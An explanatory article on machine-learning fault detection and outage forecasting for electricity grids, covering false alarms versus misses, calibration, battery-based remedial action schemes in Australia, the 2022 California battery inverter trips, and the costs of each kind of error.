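# Acting on Predicted Grid Faults: False Alarms, Misses and Automatic Battery Response

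## Grid faults, automatic responses and the two kinds of error

An electricity grid connects generators to consumers through lines, transformers and switches, and automatic devices protect it when equipment fails. The oldest of these devices follow fixed rules. For example, a relay measures the current on a line and signals a circuit breaker to open when the current exceeds a set limit. Researchers now also train classifiers, programs that learn from recorded or simulated examples, to estimate the probability that part of a grid is failing or about to fail. An automatic system can act on that estimate by discharging a battery, disconnecting some customers (load shedding) or opening a line. It will sometimes act when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or fail to act when something is (a miss).

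Few published cases describe a learned classifier directly controlling a large battery. Most of the evidence on false alarms and misses comes from rule-based protection, including its role in the 2025 blackouts in Chile and in Spain and Portugal, and from learned detectors tested on simulated grids.

### Frequency, faults and cascades

The current on a grid alternates 50 or 60 times a second, depending on the country. Generators have to match consumption from moment to moment. According to *Frequency Control*, a fact sheet from Australia's market operator, AEMO, the frequency rises when supply exceeds demand and falls when demand exceeds supply. If a large power station drops out, consumers go on drawing the same power, and the remaining generators supply the shortfall from the energy of their rotation, which slows them down. Their inertia resists the slowing and, as the US energy laboratory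 NREL explains, gives the grid time to rebalance. Solar panels and wind turbines mostly connect through electronics and add little inertia, so a grid that runs largely on them has less time to rebalance.

A fault is an abnormal condition, such as a short circuit or an equipment failure, that can cause an outage. *Reliability Fundamentals of System Protection* (2010), published by NERC, which writes North America's reliability standards, describes the usual response, in which relays sense the abnormal voltage and current and signal breakers to disconnect the damaged element. This must happen fast because short-circuit current can wreck equipment. A contingency is the loss of a line, generator or other element that operators plan for. Most faults cause one, since the breaker takes the line out of service, but a contingency can also happen without a fault, such as when a relay disconnects a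 healthy line by mistake. Operators commonly run the grid so that it would survive the loss of any single major element, a rule known as the N-1 criterion.

Chile's grid was meeting that criterion on 25 February 2025. A double-circuit 500 kV line was carrying 1,800 MW southwards, 90% of its capacity, when staff reconnected a communication channel used by the line's protection, and the protection tripped both circuits. *Chilean Grid Blackout of February 2025* (Velar, 2025) gives the grid operator's account of what followed. The two halves of the country stayed joined through a weak 220 kV link for 1.6 seconds and then separated. The centre-south, about 70% of the system, lost its imports, so its frequency fell. About 1,450 MW of generation disconnected earlier than it should have, which deepened the shortfall, and automatic load shedding partly failed. The frequency paused at 48.5 Hz, then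 fell to 47.5 Hz, the level below which Chile's grid code allows generators to disconnect. More generators disconnected, and the centre-south blacked out about four seconds after the split. The north blacked out after about four minutes.

Rising voltage can also spread a grid failure. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, reports in *28 April 2025 Blackout* that voltage in Spain climbed quickly that day while generators disconnected one after another, until all of mainland Spain and Portugal had lost power. The cascade lasted about 90 seconds, according to the trade outlet Digital Substation. An automatic response to either event would have had to act within those seconds.

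### Three tasks that share a name

People use "fault prediction" for three quite different tasks, and good results on one say little about the others.

*Fault detection* can begin only once a fault has started. Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026), in *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems*, trained three machine-learning detectors on 9,022 simulated faults on a 90 kV line. The detectors first detected a fault a median of 1.3 to 1.8 milliseconds after it began. The earliest decisions are the least reliable because the data contain only a small part of the fault. In the first decision after a fault began, the best detector missed 2.1% of faults and the weakest, a simple linear model, missed 29.3%. Once the fault had developed, they missed it in 0.007% and 1.99% of decisions respectively. A response to a detected fault has milliseconds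 to act, and it can limit the damage but can't prevent the fault.

*Survival prediction* means predicting whether the grid would hold if a given line dropped out now. Engineers call this dynamic security assessment, where "security" means the grid's ability to survive a contingency without interrupting supply. Simulating the loss is the direct way to find out, but it is slow. *A Machine-learning based Probabilistic Perspective on Dynamic Security Assessment* (Cremer and Strbac, 2019) describes a faster method, in which engineers simulate many operating conditions in advance, label each one as secure or insecure, and train a classifier to predict the label directly from quantities such as loads and voltages.

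A simple formula can label a grid as stable or unstable after a disturbance. *Revisiting data-driven dynamic security assessment with a tabular foundation model* (Arowolo, Yang and Cremer, 2026) computes (360 − δ) / (360 + δ), where δ is the largest angle in degrees between any two generators after the disturbance. The grid counts as stable if the result is positive, meaning that the angle stayed below a full turn. The paper's classifier, tested on a simulated 68-bus grid, reached an average F1 score (a single figure that counts both misses and false alarms) of about 90% with only 120 labelled examples per contingency. That would be useful for a list that an operator reads, but it looks low for a system that acts without one.

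The time a survival prediction leaves for action depends on when it runs. Arowolo and colleagues note that a prediction made before any disturbance usually runs minutes to hours ahead, so that operators can take preventive action. A variant runs just after the disturbance, uses the first measurements of the grid's reaction, and aims to activate automatic emergency controls. In Chile, that variant would have had 1.6 seconds before the grid split. Neither version estimates whether the line will drop out, and a grid can be insecure against the loss of one line all afternoon without losing it.

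*Failure forecasting* supplies that missing probability by estimating, hours ahead, how likely a particular element is to fail, given the weather or the condition of the equipment. This leaves time to charge a battery, reduce the flow on a line or send a crew. Cremer and Strbac use such forecasts as an input to survival prediction. If a line has a 1% chance of failing in the next hour, and the grid has a 20% chance of not surviving its loss, the chance that the line fails and the grid does not survive is 0.2%. They also warn that the line's chance of failing is hard to estimate because it changes with weather and wear.

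Forecasts are also hard to check afterwards. If operators reduce the flow on a line and the line doesn't fail, nobody can be sure whether the warning was wrong or the precaution worked. A detector's output is much easier to check, since the fault either happened or it didn't.

### From measurement to physical response

The detector in the study by Oelhaf and colleagues uses 48 channels of data, each with 6,400 samples a second, representing voltage and current at eight relay locations. Every 2.5 milliseconds, it takes the latest 20 milliseconds of data, one full cycle of a 50 Hz grid, and computes 304 features, such as the peak and average strength of each signal. A classifier turns these features into a score, and a calibration step converts the score into a probability of a fault. If that probability is above the decision threshold, p*, the detector outputs a trip. A designer can derive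 p* from how much harm each of the two errors does.

The study stops there and does not operate a breaker. In a working scheme, the output becomes a trigger signal that travels over a communication link to a breaker or to a battery, whose electronics can change its power in a fraction of a second. Each step takes time, and the 1.3 to 1.8 milliseconds exclude measurement filtering, communication, computing time and the time the breaker takes to operate.

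Engineers have long used remedial action schemes, also called special protection schemes or system integrity protection schemes, to trigger actions like these automatically. *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017), an order by FERC, the US energy regulator, defines them as schemes that detect predetermined conditions on the grid and automatically take corrective action. Its examples include changing or tripping generation, tripping load and reconfiguring the network, but the list is not exhaustive, so discharging a battery also qualifies. An ordinary relay isolates the failed element, whereas a remedial action scheme often acts elsewhere on the grid. A typical rule might trip some generators at the sending end of a line and discharge a battery at the receiving end if both of the line's circuits open while it carries more than 1,500 MW. A learned scheme would use a probability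 in place of the written condition.

When a person reads the warnings, they can dismiss a false alarm before it triggers any action. Cremer and Strbac propose such a procedure for control rooms. The classifier ranks every combination of operating condition and contingency by risk, and conventional simulation then checks the riskiest ones until the computing time runs out. A false alarm that is checked this way uses some computing time. But the check is too slow to run in 20 milliseconds, or in the 1.6 seconds that Chile had. Without an operator, every probability above the threshold triggers a physical action, and the scheme has the same error rate as the classifier unless designers add another check that is as fast as the automatic response.

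### The four outcomes

Each decision ends in one of four ways.

| | Fault | No fault |
|---|---|---|
| **System acts** | Correct action | False alarm |
| **System stays still** | Miss | Correct restraint |

For survival prediction, "fault" in the table means a contingency that the grid would not survive.

Protection engineers use "dependability" for a scheme's ability to act whenever it should, and "scheme security" for its ability not to act when it shouldn't. Misses count against dependability, and false alarms count against scheme security. The IEEE definition of dependability that NERC quotes is the "degree of certainty that a relay or relay system will operate correctly". The definition of scheme security replaces "will operate correctly" with "will not operate incorrectly". NERC also treats operation slower than the design speed as a dependability failure, and operation faster than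 the design speed as a failure of scheme security.

The literature uses "security" both for relays that don't operate when they shouldn't and for grids that survive disturbances. In the 2025 Chilean blackout, the line protection operated when it should not have, a failure of scheme security that led to a loss of system security. Load shedding then fell short on dependability. Velar, Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Behaviour and Instability During the 2025 Chilean Blackout*, simulated the same line trip with generator protection and emergency schemes working as the rules require, and concluded that the country could likely have avoided the collapse. They work for the grid operator, which has some interest in a finding that points to plant owners, but simulations by Chilean universities that Velar also presents agree with it.

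Relay engineers face a trade-off between the two qualities, which Pond, Lu and Mack (2009) describe in *Dependability Versus Security*. Sensitive settings risk disconnecting more of the grid than necessary, and cautious ones may fail to detect some faults. Learned detectors have the same problem, sometimes in extreme form. In *EvEMTBench* (2026), a benchmark on simulated grids, some detectors labelled almost everything a fault when tested on grids unlike those in their training data. They missed almost nothing, but their false-alarm rate was close to 100%. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on faulty and healthy data, was near 50%. Random guessing would score about the same, so this figure doesn't show that nearly all their errors were false alarms. On two familiar grids, the detectors erred the other way, missing about 19 to 26% of the time windows that contained a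 fault.

The healthy data in *EvEMTBench* and in the study by Oelhaf and colleagues come only from just before and just after faults. Neither tested its detectors on harmless disturbances, such as the surge when an operator switches on a transformer, so these false-alarm figures leave out events that a detector could mistake for a fault.

### Base rate, precision and calibration

The base rate is the share of decisions for which there is a fault. Suppose a line has ten faults a year. A forecaster that makes one decision an hour makes 8,760 a year, so its base rate is 10 in 8,760, or about 0.11%. A detector that decides every 2.5 milliseconds makes about 12.6 billion decisions a year. If each fault lasts a tenth of a second, it spans 40 decisions, so the ten faults span 400 and the base rate is roughly one in 30 million.

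Rates per decision can look tiny for this reason. In the study by Oelhaf and colleagues, the best detector gave a false trip in 0.138% of the time windows after a fault had cleared. But each simulated one-second episode contains several hundred overlapping windows, and 11.3% of the episodes had at least one false trip after clearing. If a single positive output is enough to trigger the response, the rate per episode is the relevant one.

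Precision is the share of warnings that are followed by a real fault. Suppose the hourly forecaster catches eight of the ten faults and gives a false warning in 1% of the 8,750 quiet hours, which makes about 88 false warnings. Its precision is 8 out of 96, or about 8%, so eleven of every twelve responses are unnecessary. Overall accuracy does not reflect this problem, because a forecaster that never warned would be right 99.9% of the time, more often than this one.

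Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of a fault for each of 100 hours, spread over several years, and faults follow in about ten of them, it is well calibrated at that level. If faults follow in only two, the observed frequency is 2%, and a threshold that assumes the probabilities are accurate will trigger far too often. Developers correct this by fitting a curve that maps raw scores to observed frequencies, ideally on data not used in training, as Cremer and Strbac do. Oelhaf and colleagues chose their curve by how well it matched the same data used to fit it, and they state that this does not establish calibration on new data.

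Training data create a further problem. Faults and insecure states are rare, and classifiers learn better from a balanced mix, so developers raise the share of these cases in the training data. The resulting probabilities reflect that higher share and need correcting before use, which is easiest in odds. Suppose half of the training examples were faults, so the starting odds were even, and the classifier gives a probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. In service, only one decision in 1,000 comes with a fault, so the starting odds are 1 to 999. If nothing else differs between the two settings, the same evidence now gives odds of 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. A system with its threshold at 80% would act on the uncorrected 90%, and at that reading it would be wrong more than 99 times in 100.

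## How a warning makes a battery act

How a battery can use a warning depends on how early the warning comes. A forecast made the day before an outage gives the battery time to charge and hold that charge in reserve. A signal that the grid is already losing its balance leaves a second or less, so the battery has to discharge at once. For early warnings, researchers have used learned classifiers to schedule home batteries, mostly in simulation. The large Australian batteries that respond within seconds follow fixed rules.

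### Holding charge before a forecast outage

Engineers at Texas A&M University have developed a failure forecast called the State of Risk. It is the probability that a given part of the grid will fail at a given time from selected causes, such as bad weather. *Data-driven State of Risk Prediction and Mitigation* (Kezunovic, Baembitov and Khoshjahan, 2022) applies it to distribution feeders, the lines that carry power from a substation to homes and businesses.

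Their model learns from a utility's log of past outages, which records the time, place and cause of each one. The engineers match the log with weather-station readings by time and place, and add lightning records, aerial images and data on soil and vegetation. They also connect the feeders in a graph so the model can use relationships between feeders in different places. The classifier, CatBoost, is a gradient-boosting program that builds many small decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

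On three years of data from a utility, the model had a ROC AUC of 0.939 and an F1 score of 0.856. The ROC AUC means that the model rates a random outage case as riskier than a random normal case about 94% of the time. It does not depend on a decision threshold, unlike the F1 score, which the 2022 paper computes at a threshold of 50%.

A model with good test scores can still give many false alarms if outages are more common in the test data than in service. Kezunovic, Baembitov and colleagues collect roughly as many normal cases as outage cases, according to their 2023 follow-up, *Use of ML and AI for automated outage prediction and risk management*. The 2022 paper does not state the proportion of outages in its test data. If it were also half, an F1 of 0.856 would fit a model that catches 85.6% of outages and gives a false warning in 14.4% of normal cases. On a feeder with ten outages in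 the 8,760 hours of a year, that model would give about 1,260 false warnings and eight or nine correct ones.

Baembitov, Karmacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability of the ML-Based State of Risk Predictions*, measured how quickly the forecast worsens as it becomes more specific. They used a random forest, which trains many decision trees separately and combines their votes, as a baseline for later models. They then varied two settings on data from a real network in Texas. One was the number of clusters into which they divided the network, and the other was the prediction window, the period that each forecast covers. A five-hour window counts as an outage window if an outage happens in any of the five hours. These are the F1 scores:

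| Prediction window | Whole network | 3 clusters | 7 clusters | 86 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.003 |
| 3 hours | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.018 |
| 5 hours | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.040 |
| 11 hours | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.115 |

A model that always gave a warning would come close to the perfect score in the bottom left corner, because across a whole network nearly every 11-hour window probably contains an outage. A home battery helps only if the outage is on its own feeder, so the right-hand column is the relevant one, and its forecasts are close to useless. Baembitov and colleagues attribute the decline in scores to the small number of outage cases available for training at that resolution, and suggest larger models and training methods that give more weight to rare cases.

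The 2025 paper also distinguishes the prediction window from the lead time, which is the gap between running the model and the start of the window. A longer lead time leaves more time to prepare but makes the forecast less accurate. A battery that takes two hours to charge needs at least two hours of lead time, so it can't use the more accurate forecasts made just before the outage.

In the 2022 study, the forecast goes to an aggregator, a company that controls batteries and other equipment in many buildings and sells their combined services on the wholesale market. Each building has rooftop solar panels and may have a battery, electric cars and loads that can wait, such as washing machines. The day before, the aggregator's software uses the outage probability for each feeder and hour to decide how much energy to trade and how much spinning reserve to offer. Spinning reserve is spare power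 that a connected resource can deliver within ten minutes. A battery can offer reserve only up to the energy it holds, and a building that an outage has cut off can't deliver any. Owners can use the same forecast to store energy for their own use before a risky period.

Kezunovic and colleagues simulated this for 500 homes on ten feeders in the Houston area, using the bad weather of 23 February 2016. Half the homes had batteries, and the 500 homes had 750 electric cars between them. When a feeder failed, the software first postponed the loads that could wait and cut heating and cooling to the minimum the occupants had set. It then discharged the home battery and, if that was not enough, the cars, which came last because their owners might need to drive. When repairs took an hour, the homes were short of only 0.01 MWh in total. The shortfall rose steeply with longer repairs as the batteries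 ran down. The study gives no result for the same day without the forecast, so it doesn't show whether the forecast helped.

The 2023 follow-up by Kezunovic and colleagues changes the forecast's path. The utility sends it to an energy management system in each building, which passes it to the aggregator together with the state of the building's equipment. A battery that has powered a house through an outage may be empty when the feeder comes back, and the aggregator then pays a penalty for reserve power it sold the day before but can't deliver. If the aggregator knows the outage risk when it sells reserves, it can promise less.

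None of the three papers sets a decision threshold from costs. The 2023 paper describes risk maps that show control-room staff which areas are above a "preset threshold", but it doesn't give the threshold's value or a way to choose it. The aggregator's software needs no threshold because it uses the probabilities directly, but its objective is the aggregator's profit, and outage damage to customers counts only through what the market pays. The 2025 paper discusses costs the most. It recommends assigning a cost or reward to correct warnings, false alarms, misses and correct restraint, but gives no figures for them. It also warns that repeated misses would discredit the forecaster.

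### Discharging on a trigger in South Australia

After South Australia lost power across the whole state in September 2016, ElectraNet, the state's transmission company, built a remedial action scheme called the System Integrity Protection Scheme. The scheme began operating in December 2017, and a year later ElectraNet connected it to the Hornsdale Power Reserve, a 100 MW battery that was then the largest in the world. Dayal (2019) documents the design for ElectraNet in *SA Energy Transformation RIT-T Special Protection Scheme*.

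The scheme protects the Heywood interconnector, a double-circuit link between South Australia and Victoria. If several generators in South Australia trip, generators in other states make up most of the shortfall, and the extra power flows in over the interconnector. If the flow gets too high, the generators on the two sides stop rotating in step (loss of synchronism) and the link opens. South Australia is then cut off with too little generation, much like the centre-south of Chile in 2025. The scheme is meant to keep the link closed by replacing enough of the missing power from within the state.

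It does so in this order:

1. Measurements show a large loss of generation, and the scheme signals the battery to discharge. The battery reaches its full response about 500 milliseconds after detection.
2. If the state keeps moving towards loss of synchronism, a separate trigger disconnects nine large loads in regional South Australia. This takes under 100 milliseconds from detection and removes between 170 and 250 MW of demand.
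3. If that trigger is late or fails, an import above 950 MW disconnects the same loads as a last resort. ElectraNet chose this level because its operating experience showed that a flow that high needs immediate action.
4. When the import is below 550 MW, which ElectraNet treats as a stable state, the scheme sends the battery a stop signal. The design allows ten seconds for the flow to settle.

ElectraNet uses the battery before it sheds load, even though a battery takes longer to reach full power than a breaker takes to disconnect a load. ElectraNet sets the battery's trigger much earlier than the load-shedding trigger, so the battery has typically finished responding before the load-shedding condition arises. For some events the battery is enough and no customer loses supply. But Dayal notes that the timing of the load-shedding trigger varies with the amount of generation lost and the delay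 between successive losses, so a quick series of trips could set off both responses almost together.

Raising the battery's power takes only part of the 500 milliseconds. Aurecon's *Hornsdale Power Reserve Expansion Project* (2023), a consultancy's report for the battery's owner, Neoen, states that the battery can change its output by more than 600 MW a second. Neoen had by then expanded it to 150 MW, so going from zero to full power would take about a quarter of a second. If the original battery also reached full power in that time, the other quarter of a second went to passing on the signal and to delays in the controllers.

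ElectraNet's plans for a second interconnector, to New South Wales, allowed even less time. The company simulated the sudden loss of either link and assumed that the whole response, including the battery's, would be complete 370 milliseconds after the fault began. Clearing the fault takes 120 milliseconds, which leaves 250 to detect the loss, process the measurements, send the signals and get full power from the battery. Communication takes up to 30 of those. The battery in the existing scheme took about 500 milliseconds, twice the time available. Dayal left optimising the response time to the detailed design, which would also require two independent detectors to agree before the scheme acted.

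The 2017 scheme also sheds load in a single block, tripping all nine loads whether the state is short of 50 MW or 250 MW. After AEMO recommended improvements in 2018, ElectraNet began developing a replacement, the Wide Area Protection Scheme. It uses phasor measurement units, which measure voltage and current at distant substations against a common clock, so that engineers can compare the angles of the grid's waves in different places at the same instant. A widening angle between South Australia and Victoria is a direct sign that the two are falling out of step. The new scheme also tracks how much load and battery power is available and triggers only as much as the event requires. It can also make a battery charge when the state suddenly has too much power.

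Aurecon described the replacement as nearing completion in December 2023. *Enhancing South Australia's Grid Resilience Through Synchrophasor Measurements*, by Norris, Khan and other engineers from ElectraNet and the equipment maker GE Vernova, describes the replacement's successor, which covers both interconnectors. Neither source gives the date the 2018 replacement entered service, and the engineers still had to settle some details of the successor.

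The successor calculates the shortfall in a way that avoids waiting for the interconnector. After a generator trips, the flow over the link takes about a second to swing to its peak, so an early reading makes the loss look smaller than it is. In the meantime, the rotating machines in South Australia supply the rest by slowing down. The scheme therefore adds the two:

P(imbalance) = −P(import) + k × H × RoCoF

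P(import) is the power flowing into the state, H is the state's inertia, RoCoF is the rate at which its frequency is changing, and k converts the product into megawatts. Suppose the state loses 400 MW of generation while importing nothing. A moment later, 150 MW is arriving over the link and the machines are supplying the other 250 MW as they slow down, so the frequency is falling and the last term is −250. The formula gives −150 − 250 = −400 MW, the true shortfall, while the flow over the link is only 150 MW. The accuracy of the result depends on the scheme's figure for the state's inertia, which changes as generators start and stop.

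Three other measurements can trigger a response: the difference in angle and frequency between regions, a fast or large change in frequency, and a very high flow on the links. The frequency difference shows how fast the angle difference is growing, so the scheme uses both to estimate what the angle difference will be shortly and can act before it gets that large.

The response has three levels. When a measurement crosses a lower set of thresholds, batteries raise or reduce their output. If it crosses a higher set, the scheme trips load or generation. A separate, faster device detects when both circuits of one interconnector open and immediately trips load or generation, in an amount that depends on the flow five seconds before the event. Engineers choose the thresholds by replaying large sets of simulated disturbances, each marked as one that must or must not trigger the scheme. Two control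 sites run the same logic and either can trigger the response, so a miss is less likely if one site fails.

### The Waratah scheme in New South Wales

The Waratah Super Battery stands on the site of a former coal power station north of Sydney. It can deliver 850 MW and store 1,680 MWh, and its owner, Akaysha Energy, has contracted 700 MW of its power capacity to Transgrid, the state's transmission operator. Its scheme has the same name as the original one in South Australia, but its purpose is to let Transgrid send more power through existing lines. Under the N-1 criterion, operators limit flows so that if one line drops out, the remaining lines can carry the power. If a battery can quickly relieve the remaining lines, the operator can allow higher flows.

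The control system cost A$16 million and monitors 36 lines, according to Transgrid (2025). When it detects that a line is about to overload, it signals the battery to discharge and participating generators elsewhere to adjust their output. pv magazine Australia's *Transgrid specialists deliver Australian-first control system to support Waratah super battery project* quotes the company as saying that the system responds "in seconds". That is slow by South Australian standards, but an overloaded line heats up gradually, whereas generators can fall out of step in about a second.

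Transgrid switched the scheme on at 17:58 on 1 August 2025, according to an AEMO notice reproduced in WattClarity's *Recapping operations at Waratah BESS (including enablement for SIPS)* (2025). It began with an interim obligation of 350 MW, half the contracted amount. Until then, the battery had never discharged at more than 369 MW.

According to the Energy-Storage.news article *Australia*, the battery first reached 850 MW in October 2025. That same month, one of its three large transformers failed so severely that its tank ruptured. The owner took a second transformer out of service as a precaution, which left the battery at 350 MW for months. The second transformer was back by June 2026, raising the battery's capacity to 700 MW, though only 350 MW of this was committed to the scheme. The battery reached 850 MW again on 7 September 2026. Two days later, it discharged 701 MW at 10:15 am,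 which is consistent with a test of the full 700 MW obligation.

These output figures come from market data recorded every five minutes. They show that the battery can deliver the power, but can't show how many seconds it took to respond to a signal, or whether there was a signal.

The triggers in both states are rules applied to measurements, and engineers wrote the conditions and chose the settings. Neither scheme learned from examples or outputs a probability of a fault, so neither has a decision threshold p* or any probabilities to calibrate. Their record is good evidence of how quickly and reliably batteries can respond to a trigger, but not of how often a learned trigger would go off by mistake.

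### When the battery does not respond

A battery can fail to deliver power even after a correct warning and a correct signal. A test of the classifier would count this as a success, although consumers would be no better off than if the classifier had missed the fault.

Low state of charge is the simplest cause. The energy needed depends on how long the response lasts. Holding 100 MW for ten seconds takes less than 0.3 MWh, which a large battery has unless it is practically empty. Holding 700 MW for an hour would take 700 MWh, or 42% of the Waratah battery's capacity. Batteries earn money by selling energy when prices are high, often because the grid is short of power, so an owner following the market could run the battery down just when the grid is under strain. Owners therefore have to reserve the energy, or someone has to order them to. WattClarity records such an order on 27 November 2024,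 when supply was tight in New South Wales and the Waratah battery, still being commissioned, was directed to maintain its state of charge. A response that involves charging has the opposite problem, because a full battery can't absorb power.

The battery's own electronics can also shut it down. Batteries supply direct current, which inverters convert into the grid's alternating current. Inverters can't carry much more than their rated current, so they have protection that switches them off when current or voltage goes outside set limits. A grid fault can push both outside those limits.

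This happened in California in 2022, in two events that NERC's *2022 California Battery Energy Storage System Disturbances* (2023) calls the first major ones to involve batteries. The batteries were operating normally in the market, with no fault predictor or remedial action scheme directing them, so the events are evidence only about the equipment. On 9 March a circuit breaker failed inside a gas power station in Riverside County, short-circuiting one of the grid's three phases to ground. Protection cleared the fault in about 75 milliseconds (4.5 cycles) and disconnected 694 MW of gas generation, as it was supposed to. Batteries and other plants connected through inverters then lost another 408 MW that they should have kept supplying. Solar plants were not involved because the sun had set. Batteries accounted for 124 MW of the 408 MW, about 16% of the total battery output on California's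 main grid at the time.

Three plants lost that power, and their losses varied widely:

| Plant | Battery capacity | Output lost | What happened to the inverters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66.7 MW | 20 MW | 27 of 29 tripped, at least in part |
| C | 250 MW | 73 MW | 62 of 88 tripped, and 12 more lost power for unknown reasons |
| D | 35 MW | 31 MW | All 12 that were running tripped |

At plants A and C, some inverters tripped because the current was too high and others because it was unequal between the three phases. Unequal currents are a normal effect of a short circuit on one phase, the most common type of grid fault. Plant D's output dropped to zero and took 48 minutes to recover even partly. NERC also found that some plants' central controllers delayed the return to full output after the inverters were ready.

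All four battery plants in the two California events had inverters from one manufacturer. Plants built around the same inverters can therefore fail together, just when a response is needed. Suppose a battery is available 98% of the time in ordinary operation. A designer who multiplies that figure by the classifier's success rate assumes that the battery's failures are unrelated to the grid's, which the California events contradict. The designer needs to know how often the battery works during a nearby fault, which is much harder to measure because such faults are rare.

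The second event, on 6 April, began with a fault at a new battery plant during testing, and inverter-based plants unexpectedly lost 498 MW, most of it at solar plants. One battery plant's output fell from 36 MW to 10 MW, although its owner reported that only five of 45 inverters had tripped, too few to explain the loss. Plant C's owner reported no inverter trips and attributed a drop in charging power to the battery being almost full. NERC thought it more likely that a few inverters had shut down, but couldn't be sure because the plant's meter had recorded the same value for several seconds around the fault.

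California's grid operator required battery plants to record data every 10 milliseconds, but none of the plants in either event did, and none had switched on the fast logging in their inverters. Without these records, an owner could know that a plant had lost power but not why, and could not check whether it had responded to a trigger within half a second.

After the events, the grid operator told the owners they had breached their connection agreements. All but one of the plants received new inverter software, which tolerates a greater imbalance on the direct-current side and switches sooner to the mode that keeps an inverter connected through a voltage dip. The manufacturer compared performance before and after the change in laboratory tests, and the updated plants did better during another unbalanced fault in February 2023. NERC describes this as "some evidence" that the changes work.

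## What a false alarm costs and what a miss costs

Let a be the cost of acting on a warning, L the loss from a fault if nothing is done, and e the fraction of that loss that a timely response prevents. A false alarm costs at least a, the cost of the unnecessary response. A miss costs eL − a, the loss that a response would have prevented minus the cost of responding. The remaining loss, (1 − e)L, happens with or without a warning. If a tree brings down a line, for example, someone has to repair the line however well a battery responds, so the repair is not part of the cost of the miss.

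Few published figures exist for the cost of a false alarm or a miss. The evidence comes from forecast-driven dispatch in Australia, rule-based protection and simulations, and none of it includes the cost of a false discharge by a learned fault predictor. Worked examples with round numbers can still show how much the two costs differ.

### A false battery discharge

Suppose a fault predictor makes a 100 MW battery discharge for ten minutes and no fault occurs. The owner sells 16.7 MWh at the current price, say $100 per MWh, instead of at $300 during the evening peak an hour later, and loses about $3,300 in revenue. If the alarm comes in the morning, the battery can recharge before the evening, and the owner loses little more than the energy wasted in charging and discharging.

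Each discharge also uses up part of the battery's life. If a replacement costs $200,000 per MWh of capacity and a battery lasts 5,000 full cycles, each MWh discharged uses up $40 of its value, or about $700 for this response. This brings the total cost of the false alarm to about $4,000.

A false warning from a failure forecast costs less, because the battery only has to hold its charge. But the Texas forecaster's scores could mean about 1,260 false warnings a year on one feeder and eight or nine correct ones. If a household loses 50 cents each time its battery holds charge for an hour, the false warnings cost it about $630 a year. Following the warnings is worthwhile only if each outage the forecaster catches would otherwise have cost the household more than about $74.

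A false discharge also creates a power surplus. Because no generation has been lost, the battery's 100 MW raises the frequency until other generators reduce their output. If the battery was charging at full power when the alarm came, switching to discharge changes the power balance by 200 MW. The harm from the surplus is in addition to a, which the owner pays whether or not the alarm is correct.

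AEMO's *2026 General Power System Risk Review Report* (2026) describes jumps of this kind in fleets of small batteries that one company controls together. At some market prices, the company's software can switch the whole fleet from charging at full power to discharging at full power, whereas large power stations move gradually between their targets. The software is responding to prices rather than fault warnings. AEMO sees no material effect on frequency while the fleets are small, but expects a risk as they grow. Large batteries can cause similar problems. According to WattClarity's *AEMO incident report released, on Frequency Spike due to Self-Forecast Vendor glitch*, the Waratah battery deviated from its dispatch targets on several days in August 2025, and on the 29th it apparently helped to drive the frequency the wrong way.

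A false alarm may do the most harm later, if a real fault occurs before the battery has recharged. Discharging at its contracted power for two one-hour false alarms would leave the Waratah battery with 280 of its 1,680 MWh, enough for another 24 minutes. The chance of a real fault in that period may be well above the yearly average, since a storm that causes a classifier to raise false alarms can also bring down lines. A designer who uses the average would then underestimate the harm.

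Errors in generation forecasts can use up reserves in the same way. When wind and solar farms deliver less than forecast, the frequency drifts down and batteries respond automatically. The batteries can stop the drift, but AEMO warns that they may use up reserves meant for a contingency. If a generator trips at that moment, the grid has less reserve available to respond.

### False load shedding and false line trips

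When an automatic system disconnects customers by mistake, the customers bear most of the cost. Economists measure this cost using the value of lost load, an estimate of how much customers would pay to avoid losing one MWh of supply. It is far higher than the price of electricity because the people and machines that depend on a MWh usually produce much more value than it costs. Planners use the same idea to decide how much to spend on reliability. For example, the AEMC, which makes the rules for Australia's electricity market, says the country's reliability standard weighs the cost of investment against the value customers place on reliability (AEMC, 2026).

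At a value of lost load of $30,000 per MWh, which is on the order of what regulators in several rich countries use, disconnecting 100 MW of customers for ten minutes costs $500,000. That is 125 times the cost of the false battery discharge of the same size and length. South Australia's original protection scheme disconnects between 170 and 250 MW in one block. At the same value, a false trigger that left those customers without power for half an hour would cost between $2.6 million and $3.8 million.

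A single value of lost load hides large differences between customers. A household loses little from a one-minute interruption and a lot from one that lasts a day. A factory may need hours to restart after a minute without power, so its cost depends little on how soon the supply returns. Some large customers agree to be disconnected in exchange for a payment, which gives a direct price for shedding them.

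Opening a healthy line often disconnects no customers, because under the N-1 criterion the other lines can carry the power. The immediate cost may only be more expensive generation while the operator reduces flows. But until the line returns, losing another line could overload the rest. If the grid has little margin, the trip can cause a collapse, as it did in Chile in February 2025 after a false alarm from rule-based protection. In areas prone to wildfire, some utilities accept more unnecessary trips because a missed fault can start a fire.

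### The price of a miss

If a classifier misses a fault, other automatic devices usually still act. Relays disconnect the faulted line, and load shedding disconnects customers if the frequency falls too far. The cost of the miss is therefore the difference between the outcome with the classifier's response and the outcome with these devices alone.

In South Australia, for example, the battery alone is enough in some events. If its trigger misses one of those and the load-shedding trigger works, the same block of customers loses supply, so the miss does as much harm as a false alarm by the load-shedding trigger.

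The cost is much higher if the backup devices fail too. A state that consumes 1,500 MW and goes without power for five hours loses 7,500 MWh, worth $225 million at the same value of lost load. If one in 50 misses ended that way, blackouts would add $4.5 million to the average cost of a miss, more than the load shedding does. The estimate of L therefore depends heavily on how often the backup devices fail, and engineers have few blackouts to estimate that from.

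Failures can spread far from their origin. On 25 May 2021, an event inside one Queensland power station led to the loss of 3,045 MW of scheduled generation. It affected four regions and triggered load shedding, according to AEMO's *Trip of multiple generators and lines in Central Queensland* (2021). A classifier monitoring only the lines around the station would have covered a small part of that loss.

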